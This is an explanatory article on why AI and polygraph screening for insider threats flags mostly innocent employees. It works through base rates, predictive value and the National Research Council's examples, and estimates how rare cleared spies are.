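# Base rates and false positives when AI screens people for insider threats

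## What insider-threat screening is and where AI enters it

Insider-threat screening means checking an organization's staff and prospective hires for the few who might spy, steal, leak or sabotage. Intelligence services, weapons laboratories and their contractors have done this for decades with background investigations, interviews and the polygraph, or "lie detector", which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance during questioning. Companies with valuable secrets do some of this too. Software now does part of the work. Depending on the system, it collects records, scores behavior, summarizes a file for an official or recommends what to do about a person.

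Very few employees turn out to be spies or saboteurs, and every screening method makes mistakes. Because nearly everyone screened is loyal, even a low error rate can flag more loyal employees than insiders, and those wrongly flagged may lose a job or a clearance. The question is whether automated screening can find the few insiders without harming too many loyal employees.

### Who counts as an insider threat

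The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider broadly, as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair workers with badges. The threat is that an insider will do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", a phrase the Department of Energy's *Insider Threat* also uses in its definition. It therefore covers someone who mistypes an address and emails a confidential file to a competitor, or who lets a stranger follow them through a secure door.

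The wide definition, which includes carelessness, is reasonable for a security office that wants to limit all losses. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry association, gives unintentional harm its own heading. But including carelessness makes a screen harder to judge, because carelessness is common and espionage is rare, and a tool that is good at finding carelessness may be useless for finding espionage. A narrower definition is more useful here: an insider threat is a person with authorized access who deliberately uses it to harm the organization or its country.

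Four kinds of deliberate act matter most. Espionage is spying to obtain confidential information for military, political, strategic or financial advantage. Theft includes taking trade secrets and code, which the thief sometimes helped create. Sabotage is damage to buildings, equipment or computer systems, and can be as simple as deleting code. Leaking is the unauthorized disclosure of information, which CISA lists among the ways resentful employees "get even".

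*Insider Risk Evaluation and Audit* (Shaw, Fischer and Rose, 2009), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, reports that greed, disgruntlement, divided loyalties and ego recur as motives among insider offenders. Offenders also often show similar early signs, such as conflict with a supervisor. A screen built from those signs would rest on research that starts from known offenders and works backwards. Without controlled studies, Shaw and colleagues did not know whether people with all the documented risk indicators were significantly more likely to offend than people with few or none, and they declined to recommend any profile for picking out individuals.

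### One employee, from application to leak inquiry

An engineer who applies for a job involving classified work at a US government agency will go through screening at five points, and AI does something different at each.

The first is hiring. An employer can verify her application, call her references, interview her, and test her for drugs. Some employers add a psychological assessment or a polygraph, though a 1988 law sharply limited polygraphs in American employment. The federal government can take people on before completing a full investigation. Under the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued by the offices that oversee intelligence and federal personnel (ODNI and OPM), an agency may make a preliminary decision once the most productive record checks are back. It may even grant her temporary access to classified information. The agency makes that decision, but a tool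 to handle preliminary decisions is planned. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, lists August 2026 as the tool's target date.

To get her clearance, the engineer next fills in a long electronic questionnaire, computers check records about her, and investigators do fieldwork. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting*. Officials then adjudicate, or decide whether to grant the clearance, and she can appeal a denial. In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), Mark Nehmer, an analytics chief at DCSA, said that the AI software makes "these little tiny decisions" and passes a package of evidence to a senior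 analyst, who reaches the conclusion. He did not name the systems. By his account, the analyst decides from a file that software has assembled, and will find it hard to correct for something the software left out.

Simpler cases may get no manual review. A federal service called eVetting automates the adjudication of "less complex cases", and by the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it had 39 user agencies out of a planned 68. The Performance Accountability Council counts the saved labor as a main benefit. It describes the service as automation, which need not involve machine learning. The distinction matters little to an applicant, who cares whether a person looks at her file before the decision.

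Once cleared, the engineer enters continuous vetting. The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years, but DCSA retired nearly all of those periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Automated checks now search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for as long as she remains eligible. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, a match produces an alert, DCSA staff judge whether it is valid and worth pursuing, and investigators and adjudicators then gather facts and decide. In a 2021 case that the Department of War presented as a success, the alert concerned a fugitive arrest warrant, which takes little more than a database lookup to find. MeriTalk reported that by April 2024 DCSA was exploring adding AI to the process.

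Alerts create work and delays even when they lead nowhere. DCSA's backlog of investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter of 2026, partly because of follow-up on alerts. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts hold up employees' moves to new positions (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

Meanwhile her employer may be monitoring her computer. This is standard advice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), for example, recommends tools that monitor employees' actions and correlate the results. The data are log-ins, files opened and copied, devices plugged in, and messages sent. No official could read all of it, so software has a larger role here than in a clearance decision. It typically compares her activity with her own past or with her colleagues' and gives it a score. An analyst reviews only the people with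 the highest scores and decides what to do about them, so the scores determine whose activity is reviewed at all. In the federal government, a formal inquiry may then fall to counterintelligence, security, law enforcement or an inspector general.

Suppose, finally, that a newspaper prints the contents of a document from her office, and security staff have to find out who leaked it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a custom model that OpenAI is said to use for this. The article relays a report in The Information that rests on one unnamed source. Security staff reportedly give the model the published article, and it searches internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It then returns the files or channels that contain the information and the names of people who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this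 way.

A case from autumn 2026 is better documented. On September 30 a recording device turned up behind a television in an OpenAI conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), the company told the Associated Press that it had used its models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and so to identify the employee who had planted it. OpenAI fired the engineer and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him. Prosecutors have charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but he has not been convicted.

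### The four outcomes of a screen

Even complex screening software ultimately either flags a person or does not, and the person either is an insider threat or is not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Really an insider threat | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: a caught insider | False positive: a wrongly suspected employee |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: a missed insider | True negative: an employee rightly left alone |

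Three standard terms describe shares of the people in this table. They follow the usage of medical testing, which the US National Research Council's scientific review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied to security screening. The base rate is the share of everyone screened who are real insiders (the left-hand column). Sensitivity is the share of real insiders the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags.

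A security officer dealing with a flagged employee needs to know the screen's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really are insider threats. People often confuse this with sensitivity, the share of real insider threats that the screen flags. Even if a screen has a sensitivity of 90 percent, the chance that a particular flagged employee is guilty may still be tiny, because it also depends on the base rate and the false positive rate. The false positive index expresses the same information as the number of innocent people flagged for each real insider threat flagged.

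Most screens produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more insiders but also flags more innocent people. In one illustration from the National Research Council, moving from a "friendly" to a "suspicious" threshold raises the share of liars caught from 50 to 88 percent and the share of truthful people flagged from 12 to 50 percent, with no change in the test itself. Analysts therefore also use an accuracy index, A, which covers all thresholds and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect accuracy. They can use it to compare two tests, but not to decide where to put the threshold. The Council's committee called that decision a policy choice and found that the agencies it spoke to showed little awareness that they were making one.

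These figures are meaningful only with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who really was an insider threat, and that knowledge is scarce. A spy who passes a screen looks like an honest employee in the records until someone catches him. A rejected applicant never starts the job, so no one can see whether the screen was right.

The definition of a threat can shift even within one program. Among the first 2,000 people in a polygraph program at the Department of Energy, 85 showed a "significant response", and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor lapses. Officials had told the committee that the program was looking for serious breaches, so all 85 were false positives unless they had concealed something worse. Some officials counted them as successes because each had confessed to something. But the committee had also heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a clearance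 has committed some small infraction. If small infractions count, the screen may have missed many among the employees who passed. The claimed successes depend on counting small infractions for the people who failed the test but not for those who passed.

### Screening everyone and investigating an event

In the leak inquiry, investigators know that someone leaked and have to find out who. The four checks before it are forms of screening, in which nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find.

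An investigator can ask about a particular act, and both sides know what a truthful answer would be. A screener has to ask broader questions, such as whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorized person. The National Research Council gives several reasons to expect screening to be harder. An honest engineer may react to that question because she once carried a report down the hall without wrapping it properly. Screening applicants is harder still because it also assumes that someone who lies about, say, past drug use is more likely to betray secrets later.

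The base rate is also higher in an investigation, because investigators can narrow the field to people who were in the building or had opened the file. A test that flags mostly guilty people among criminal suspects may flag almost entirely innocent people among a laboratory's staff. Investigators can also check a suspicion against physical facts, such as where a device came from, but a high score for unusual behavior often cannot be checked this way.

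Evidence from investigations provides little information about screening. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate polygraph accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the committee judged that generalizing from them to screening was not justified. The Department of Energy made a similar distinction in 2006, when it ended polygraph screening without specific cause (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009).

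The same caution applies to the OpenAI arrest. If the company's account is right, its models helped trace a device that had already been found. That is some evidence that AI is useful in an investigation, but hardly any evidence about whether a model monitoring the whole staff in August would have flagged this engineer, or how many of his colleagues it would also have flagged.

Some uses of AI fall in between. The National Research Council described "focused screening", in which investigators examine a large group for ties to one known organization and can ask specific questions. Searching every employee's messages for the source of a published article is similar. A leak has occurred, and the model can match messages against the article's text, but the search still covers the whole staff and produces a list of people who had access to the information, most of whom will have leaked nothing.

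## Why a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people

A doctor tests a patient for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and this patient's result is positive. The chance that the patient is ill is about 1 percent, though many people would guess it is close to 100 percent. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. The other 999,900 are healthy, and 1 percent of them, or 9,999 people, also test positive.

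The example comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a paper on detecting computer break-ins. He writes that the answer surprised him too. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. The same calculation applies to screening a staff for spies.

### The formulas

Suppose an organization screens N people. Let b be the base rate, S the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Then b·N of the people are insider threats, and the screen flags S·b·N of them. The other (1 − b)·N are innocent, and the screen flags f·(1 − b)·N of those. Dividing the insiders flagged by everyone flagged gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

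positive predictive value = S·b / (S·b + f·(1 − b))

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from the chance that a guilty person is flagged to the chance that a flagged person is guilty. Dividing the innocent people flagged by the insiders flagged gives the false positive index:

false positive index = f·(1 − b) / (S·b)

Positive predictive value equals 1 / (1 + index), where the index is the number of innocent people flagged for each spy flagged. If a screen flags 200 innocent people for each spy, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is 1 in 201.

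Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, writes the same rule in terms of odds, which separates the quality of the test from the rarity of the target. The odds that a flagged person is guilty equal the odds before the test multiplied by S/f, where S is the share of insiders the screen flags and f is the share of innocent people it flags. If a screen flags 80 percent of insiders and 1 percent of innocent people, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 80. When one employee in 10,000 is an insider, that raises the odds from 1:9,999 to only about 1:125. Someone who takes the factor of 80 as a sign of near-certain guilt commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

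### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A standard example in security screening comes from the National Research Council. A government agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the council's committee thought polygraphs could achieve in the field. The agency wants to catch most of the spies, so it sets the threshold to flag 80 percent of them.

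Eight spies fail the test and two pass. At that threshold, the test also flags 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 1,598 people. In total, 1,606 employees fail, with about 200 innocent people for each spy. The test's positive predictive value, the share of those flagged who are spies, is therefore 0.5 percent. The agency cannot tell the eight spies from the rest using the test results alone.

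The agency can raise the threshold so that fewer people fail. The Council calculated the results for two higher thresholds, and also for the same test given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty.

| Share of guilty people flagged | Employees: spies flagged | Employees: innocent flagged | Suspects: guilty flagged | Suspects: innocent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 | 1,598 | 4,000 | 800 |
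| 50 percent | 5 | 340 | 2,500 | 170 |
| 20 percent | 2 | 39 | 1,000 | 19 |

At the highest threshold, 41 employees fail, few enough for a security office to investigate. But 39 of them are innocent, and eight of the ten spies pass.

Among the suspects, 83 percent of those who fail at the lowest threshold are guilty, as are 98 percent of those who fail at the highest. The test is no more accurate than before. It still flags 16 percent of innocent people at the lowest threshold, but the group now contains only 5,000 innocent people and 5,000 guilty ones.

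The example also shows why the percentage of correct results describes a screen poorly. The test classifies 84 percent of employees correctly at the lowest threshold and 99.5 percent at the highest, where it misses most of the spies. An official who declared everyone loyal without testing anyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The same problem affects newer work. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 385 computer logs, of which 381 (99 percent) were ordinary and four showed an insider threat. According to the paper, a model could score almost perfect accuracy on such data by never reporting a threat.

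### The curve that links sensitivity to false positives

The agency cannot choose the test's sensitivity and false positive rate separately. Suppose it plots everyone's test scores as two bell-shaped curves, one for innocent people and another, further to the right, for spies. The curves overlap because some innocent people react strongly and some spies stay calm. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the test flags everyone to the right of it. Moving the line left therefore flags more spies and more innocent people.

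The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the share of spies flagged against the share of innocent people flagged for every position of the cutoff line. The accuracy index A is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen spy scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent person. If A is 0.90, the innocent person scores higher in one such pair in ten. That is a respectable result for comparing two people, but the agency has to compare each spy with 9,990 innocent people.

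The curve also means that the agency must flag more and more innocent people to catch each further spy. In the example, it flags 39 innocent people to catch the first two spies. Catching three more adds 301, and the next three add 1,258. The last two spies score well inside the normal range for innocent employees, so catching them would mean flagging a large part of the staff.

These figures come from a model that assumes the two bell curves have the same width. The National Research Council chose this model for simplicity and warned readers not to take the numbers literally, but it expected any credible alternative to give results of the same order of magnitude.

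### Why the base rate matters most

The National Research Council concluded that the base rate is "by far the most important" of the three factors that determine the false positive index, which is the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person flagged. The figures below are values of this index from the council's calculations.

| Base rate | A = 0.60, 80 percent of guilty flagged | A = 0.90, 80 percent of guilty flagged | A = 0.90, 20 percent of guilty flagged |
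|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 741 | 208 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 73 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

(The 208 here and the 200 in the example describe the same case. The difference appears to come from rounding the false positive rate.)

Replacing a test that is barely better than guessing with a very good one, at the same sensitivity, cuts the index by a factor of three or four. Raising the good test's threshold until it misses most of the spies cuts the index by another factor of ten. Testing a group of suspects, half of them guilty, instead of a staff with one spy in 1,000 cuts it by a factor of 1,000.

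The index is the product of f/S, which depends on the test and its threshold, and (1 − b)/b, which depends only on the group. For any test better than guessing, f/S is below 1, and for the tests in the table it ranges from about 0.02 to 0.74. The second factor, (1 − b)/b, is 1 when half the group is guilty and 999 when one person in 1,000 is.

This finding holds for the range of tests the Council considered, but not for every possible test. The two terms in the formula count equally, so a test with a small enough f/S can overcome any base rate. DNA matching does this, but no test of loyalty comes close to its accuracy. Pollanen puts the chance of a coincidental DNA match at about one in a trillion, so even a search through a million people's profiles is unlikely to turn up an innocent match, and a match remains strong evidence.

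An organization can sometimes raise the base rate by screening fewer people. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended polygraph tests only for the FBI personnel who might pose the greatest risk to national security, and claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The National Research Council replied that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but leaves each positive result just as likely to be false. That is correct if the smaller group contains the same share of spies as the whole staff, but if spies are more common in it, a positive result is less likely to be false. People with the most sensitive access can do the most damage but are not necessarily more likely to be spies, so the commission would have needed evidence about base rates to support its claim.

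### How low the false positive rate would have to be

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a security office will accept one false alarm for each real insider it flags, so that half of the people it investigates are guilty. Setting the index to 1 and solving for f gives:

f = S·b / (1 − b)

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the false positive rate f can be at most 0.08 percent if at least half of the flagged people are to be guilty. In the example of 10,000 employees, the test could then flag only eight of the 9,990 innocent people. It actually flags 1,598, about 200 times too many. On the Council's bell-curve model, a test would need an accuracy index of about 0.998 to meet this requirement. If the office wanted nine out of ten flagged people to be guilty, the false positive rate would have to be nine times lower still, or roughly 0.009 percent.

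If spies are ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to be ten times lower to keep the same predictive value. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on measuring defenses against deepfakes and other deception, gives an example. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, a defense that stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1 percent of harmless interactions is right 47.6 percent of the time when it steps in. If attacks are ten times rarer, cutting the wrongful interference to 0.1 percent yields almost the same figure, 47.4 percent. The accuracy index does not change with the base rate, so a buyer who sees only that number cannot tell how many alarms will be false.

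Measured predictive values can mislead too, because researchers usually test on data that contain far more guilty cases than real life does. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, 46 percent of the main test set is fraudulent. The benchmark also includes test sets with between 5 percent and 0.05 percent fraudulent sites, and every detector tested performed worse as that percentage fell.

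A screen's false positive rate also depends on which innocent people it screens. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) provides figures from a different field, the detection of attacks on AI agents. One detector, with an accuracy index of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 percent of "hard negatives", a separate group of harmless cases. When attacks made up 2 percent of a mixed set of runs, it produced 12 false alerts for each true one. At 0.1 percent, by the paper's calculation, only 0.4 percent of alerts would be true, or about 250 false alerts for each true one. That lies between the Council's figures for tests with A at 0.90 and at 0.80. A workplace presumably has hard negatives too, such as a system administrator whose job includes copying large numbers of files at night.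 A vendor that measured its false positive rate on ordinary office workers would underestimate how many alarms administrators would set off.

Combining many indicators can also make the false positive rate higher than people expect. Pollanen imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one of them. The chance of matching 15 attributes picked in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But an innocent person will match five of the 1,000 on average, and about one in 4,400 will match at least 15, whichever they are. If the system flags everyone who does, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. If one real target also lives there and is flagged, a given flagged person has a 1 in 227 chance of being the target.

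Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent such failures, but the example does not show this. If the system required 20 matches instead of 15, the same formula would give fewer than one false alert in the whole city. Whether that would help depends on how many matches a real target has, which the example does not specify. Pollanen's model also treats the attributes as independent. In practice they are correlated, since someone who works near one suspicious address will probably pass several, and this makes high counts among innocent people more common.

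### The same argument in computer security

Axelsson brought this reasoning into computer security when researchers were mostly trying to detect more attacks. He considered a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

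Suppose a detector screens about 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. It catches both but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. That produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2 percent of alarms are real. To make two thirds of the alarms real, the false alarm rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000, even with perfect detection. If the detector catches only 70 percent of break-ins at that rate, the share of real alarms drops only slightly, to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognize attacks.

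No one had tested experimentally how many false alarms people will tolerate in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. From these he judged that most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. If he was right, even the target of one false alarm per real one is too lenient for a system that people must respond to every day.

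Axelsson first made the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), where he doubted that any kind of detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of attacks. By 2000, he had compared published test results with this requirement and was less doubtful. Some detectors that look for the known signatures of particular attacks came close to meeting it, but those that look for unusual behavior had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. This is a problem for insider screening because an employee who misuses legitimate access often leaves no known signature, so unusual behavior may be the only thing to detect.

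Axelsson acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate, treated all intrusions as alike, and counted ten log records as one event for convenience. The last choice matters when his figures are applied to people. In an office of two dozen users, even one false alarm a day puts each of them under suspicion about once a month.

The same calculation produces larger numbers at larger organizations. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's system for detecting insider threats, gives the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day. A false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. The paper reports a rate below 0.01 percent for Google's system. At that rate, an employee's chance of being wrongly flagged still depends on how often the system repeats the test.

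### When a low predictive value is acceptable

A screen with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the Council's example, the 1,606 employees who fail include eight of the ten spies. An investigator who picks any employee at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a spy. Picking from those who fail raises the chance to about 1 in 200, which makes the search about five times more efficient. If the investigator can check all 1,606 cheaply, discreetly and reliably, the screen may be well worth having. But if the agency suspends all of them, it harms 1,598 loyal people and loses their work.

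The number of false alarms an organization can tolerate depends on how the harm done by acting on a flag compares with the harm it may prevent. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that a bank can tolerate many false alarms about phone calls if each one leads only to a callback before a large transfer, but far fewer if each one blocks a routine call. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a mathematical study of how to respond to such signals, notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but that a detection system is useless if everyone ignores its signals.

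Doctors screen for cancer with tests whose positive results are mostly false, because they can follow up with a more exact test such as a biopsy. The National Research Council found no such second test for the polygraph, so it advised that a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation. A screen is worth using only if its benefits outweigh its harms and expense, which the formulas do not include. The council rejected the idea that beating guesswork is enough.

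An employee proves little by passing the test. At the lowest of the three thresholds, two of the 8,394 people who pass are spies, or about 1 in 4,200, which is some improvement on the 1 in 1,000 before the test. At the highest threshold, eight of the 9,959 who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,250, so the agency knows hardly more about these people than it did before. Yet after talking with officials at several agencies, including the FBI, the National Research Council believed that many of them regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as "cleared".

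## How rare insiders are, and how well that can be known

The agency in the National Research Council's example had ten spies among 10,000 employees. The committee chose those numbers for illustration, and real spies appear to be far rarer. The committee also noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history.

The FBI figure is a rate over whole careers. A security office that screens its current staff needs to know what share are spying now. To estimate the number of new cases each year, it needs the share who start spying in a given year. For the same group, the career rate can be 20 times the yearly rate.

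### Known spies among people with clearances

The best public count comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research center. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) lists 209 Americans who spied or tried to during those years. The count includes people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage was clear. Of the 209, 67 began in 1990 or later, and 37 of those 67 held a security clearance when they began.

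That makes 37 people in 26 years, or about 1.4 a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 4,030,625 people eligible for a clearance in its *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, so the yearly rate is about 1 in 2.8 million eligible people.

The denominator is rough because there are few official totals for most of the period. The 2012 total was only the third ever prepared for the whole government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. But other reasonable denominators give similar rates. Using the 2013 peak of 5.1 million cleared people lowers the rate to about 1 in 3.6 million, while using only the 2.8 million people who actually had access to secrets in 2017 raises it to 1 in 2 million.

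The share of people spying at any moment depends on the yearly rate and on how long spies last. Of the 67 spies in Herbig's recent cases, the authorities intercepted 19 before they passed anything on. Another 14 lasted less than a year, 22 between one and five years, and 12 longer. If the longest group averaged ten years, the overall average is about three years. So about four known spies with clearances were active at any one time, or roughly 1 in a million cleared people. Over a 20-year career, the chance of becoming a known spy is about 1 in 140,000, which is close to the Council's figure for the FBI.

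| | Known spies, 1990–2015 | If the true number were ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Starts spying in a given year | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 280,000 |
| Is spying on a given day | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ever spies in a 20-year career | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

The rate was higher in the 1980s, when 50 people with clearances began spying, an average of five a year. If four to five million people held clearances then, the yearly rate was between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in a million. Herbig attributes the surge partly to young enlisted men who wanted money and were mostly bad at espionage.

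*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a second PERSEREC study, found a similar number of cases per year. It identified 83 people who took Defense Department material, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. At least 53 of them, or about 1.7 a year, held clearances when they started. Many of the cases probably also appear in Herbig's list, so the study is only a weak check on her count.

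Newer figures are hard to come by. PERSEREC closed in October 2024, according to *Personnel Security*, a page from its parent office, OPA. A court-martial convicted a Navy chief, Bryce Pedicini, of attempted espionage in 2024, according to Ziezulewicz's *Inside the trial of a former chief convicted of attempted espionage* (2024). In November 2026 an Army sergeant, Jian Zhao, pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass defense information to people connected to China, according to the Justice Department's *Active-Duty U.S. Army Sergeant Pleads Guilty in Conspiracy to Gather and Transfer* (2026). A few reported cases can't establish a rate, but even if ten cleared people a year were now starting to spy, seven times the earlier figure, the rate would be only 1 in 400,000 a year.

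Known spies are more common among Top Secret holders than among other cleared people. In Herbig's recent group, 26 of the 37 held Top Secret clearances, although only about a third of cleared people did in 2017. The known yearly rate is about 1 in 1.3 million for Top Secret holders and 1 in 6.4 million for those with lower clearances. The Webster commission needed evidence like this when it proposed testing only the FBI's most sensitive staff. These figures suggest that such a restriction raises the base rate, but only to about twice the rate among all cleared people. Investigators may watch Top Secret holders more closely, which would exaggerate the difference.

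None of these rates quite fits job applicants. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence, for 74 of their 83 offenders, that the person had chosen the job in order to steal. Most future spies are therefore not yet spies when they apply, and they would pass even a test that perfectly detected current disloyalty.

### How the definition changes the rate

The word "espionage" covers more than it used to. Herbig's list includes leaks to the press, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, breaking export controls and stealing trade secrets for a foreign power. "Classic" espionage (passing national defense secrets to a foreign government) made up about 95 percent of cases that began before 1990 but 78 percent of later ones. She attributes this to the authorities' growing tendency to treat the other offenses as espionage. The count can therefore rise because prosecution policy has changed.

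The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian research organization, counted state and commercial espionage together. It identified 1,485 spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, or about 50 a year, which is 35 times the yearly number of cleared spies in Herbig's data. Yet its rate of 1 in 6.5 million people a year is lower than the 1 in 2.8 million calculated above, because it divides by the whole US population, most of whom have no secrets to steal. Both rates are correct, but a company that used Cato's rate for its own engineers would badly underestimate how common theft is among people with access to secrets.

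No comparable rate seems to exist for deliberate data theft by employees. Shaw and colleagues drew on more than 250 insider cases from Carnegie Mellon University, over 100 from PERSEREC and 85 from private consulting, but collections like these don't include the total number of employees, which is needed to calculate a rate. Companies need not report such thefts and may prefer to dismiss someone quietly. Data theft is presumably much more common than espionage, since the thief needs no foreign government and can take files to the next job.

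Careless or improper handling of secrets is more common still. The Council expected disclosure to unauthorized people, including "pillow talk", to be far more frequent than espionage or sabotage. In the Energy Department's polygraph program, about 1 person in 24 admitted a minor lapse, and that figure omits everyone who had one but did not react to the questions. The base rate for minor lapses is therefore at least 40,000 times the base rate for known spies.

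Industry surveys often count different kinds of insider problems together. Shaw and colleagues cite a 2007 survey by the Computer Security Institute in which 59 percent of respondents reported insider problems. That figure cannbe converted into a share of employees without knowing how many people were involved at each organization. Suppose each respondent spoke for a firm of 10,000 employees. The rate would be about 1 employee in 17,000 if every affected firm had one culprit, and about 1 in 170 if every affected firm had 100. The survey result would be 59 percent in both cases. It also does not separate thieves from people who merely misused the network, so a vendor who quotes it to sell a spy-detection system is using the wrong base rate.

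### Spies nobody has caught

All the estimates for espionage rest on known cases. Herbig has no doubt that there are others, some that the authorities have kept quiet and some they have not discovered. Discovery can take many years. In one case from her data, Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she went on to work for several US government agencies. The FBI learned about her only in 2002, from a spy she had recruited, and the public learned in 2013.

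Late discovery also distorts trends. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent of those who began before 1980 to 18 percent of those who began after 1989, which Herbig calls heartening. Part of that fall may be an artifact, because a list that ends in 2015 includes people who began spying in 2005 and were soon caught, but omits any who began then and were still undetected.

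Any estimate of how many insiders go undetected is a guess. An opinion column carried by BNN Bloomberg (2018) argued that Americans underestimate the number of spies among them, but acknowledged that the claim is hard to test. Even allowing for ten times as many major threats as the press had reported, the Council judged that the base rate would be very low. Although the factor of ten was assumed rather than measured, it is useful for seeing how much undetected cases matter.

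The table below gives the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person is guilty, for two screens that each catch 80 percent of spies. The first is the Council's example, which flags 16 percent of innocent people. The second is hypothetical and flags 0.1 percent of them.

| Base rate | Flags 16 percent of innocent people | Flags 0.1 percent of innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 percent | 0.08 percent |
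| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 percent | 44 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 percent | 89 percent |

If there are ten times as many spies as the known cases, the predictive value rises tenfold, from the first row to the second. Even then, an employee flagged by the first screen has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a spy. For half of the people it flags to be spies, one employee in six would have to be a spy. No plausible number of undetected spies comes near that, so it is possible to conclude that most people flagged by a screen of this quality are not spies without knowing the base rate well.

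Half of the better screen's flags would be right if about one employee in 800 were an insider threat. That rate is implausible for espionage but perhaps not for theft of company files, so a buyer would need to know which of the two a vendor means by "insider threat".

### Warning signs without a comparison group

When spies are so rare, studying the ones who got caught can help find others only if someone also checks how many innocent people share their traits.

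A trait can be common among spies and still barely help identify them. Sex is a simple example, because a rough figure exists for innocent employees as well. In Herbig's most recent group of spies, 91 percent were men. But she also reports that four times as many men as women hold the government and military jobs that give access to secrets, so about 80 percent of the innocent people in those jobs are men. Learning that an employee is a man therefore multiplies the odds that he is a spy by only 91/80, or about 1.1.

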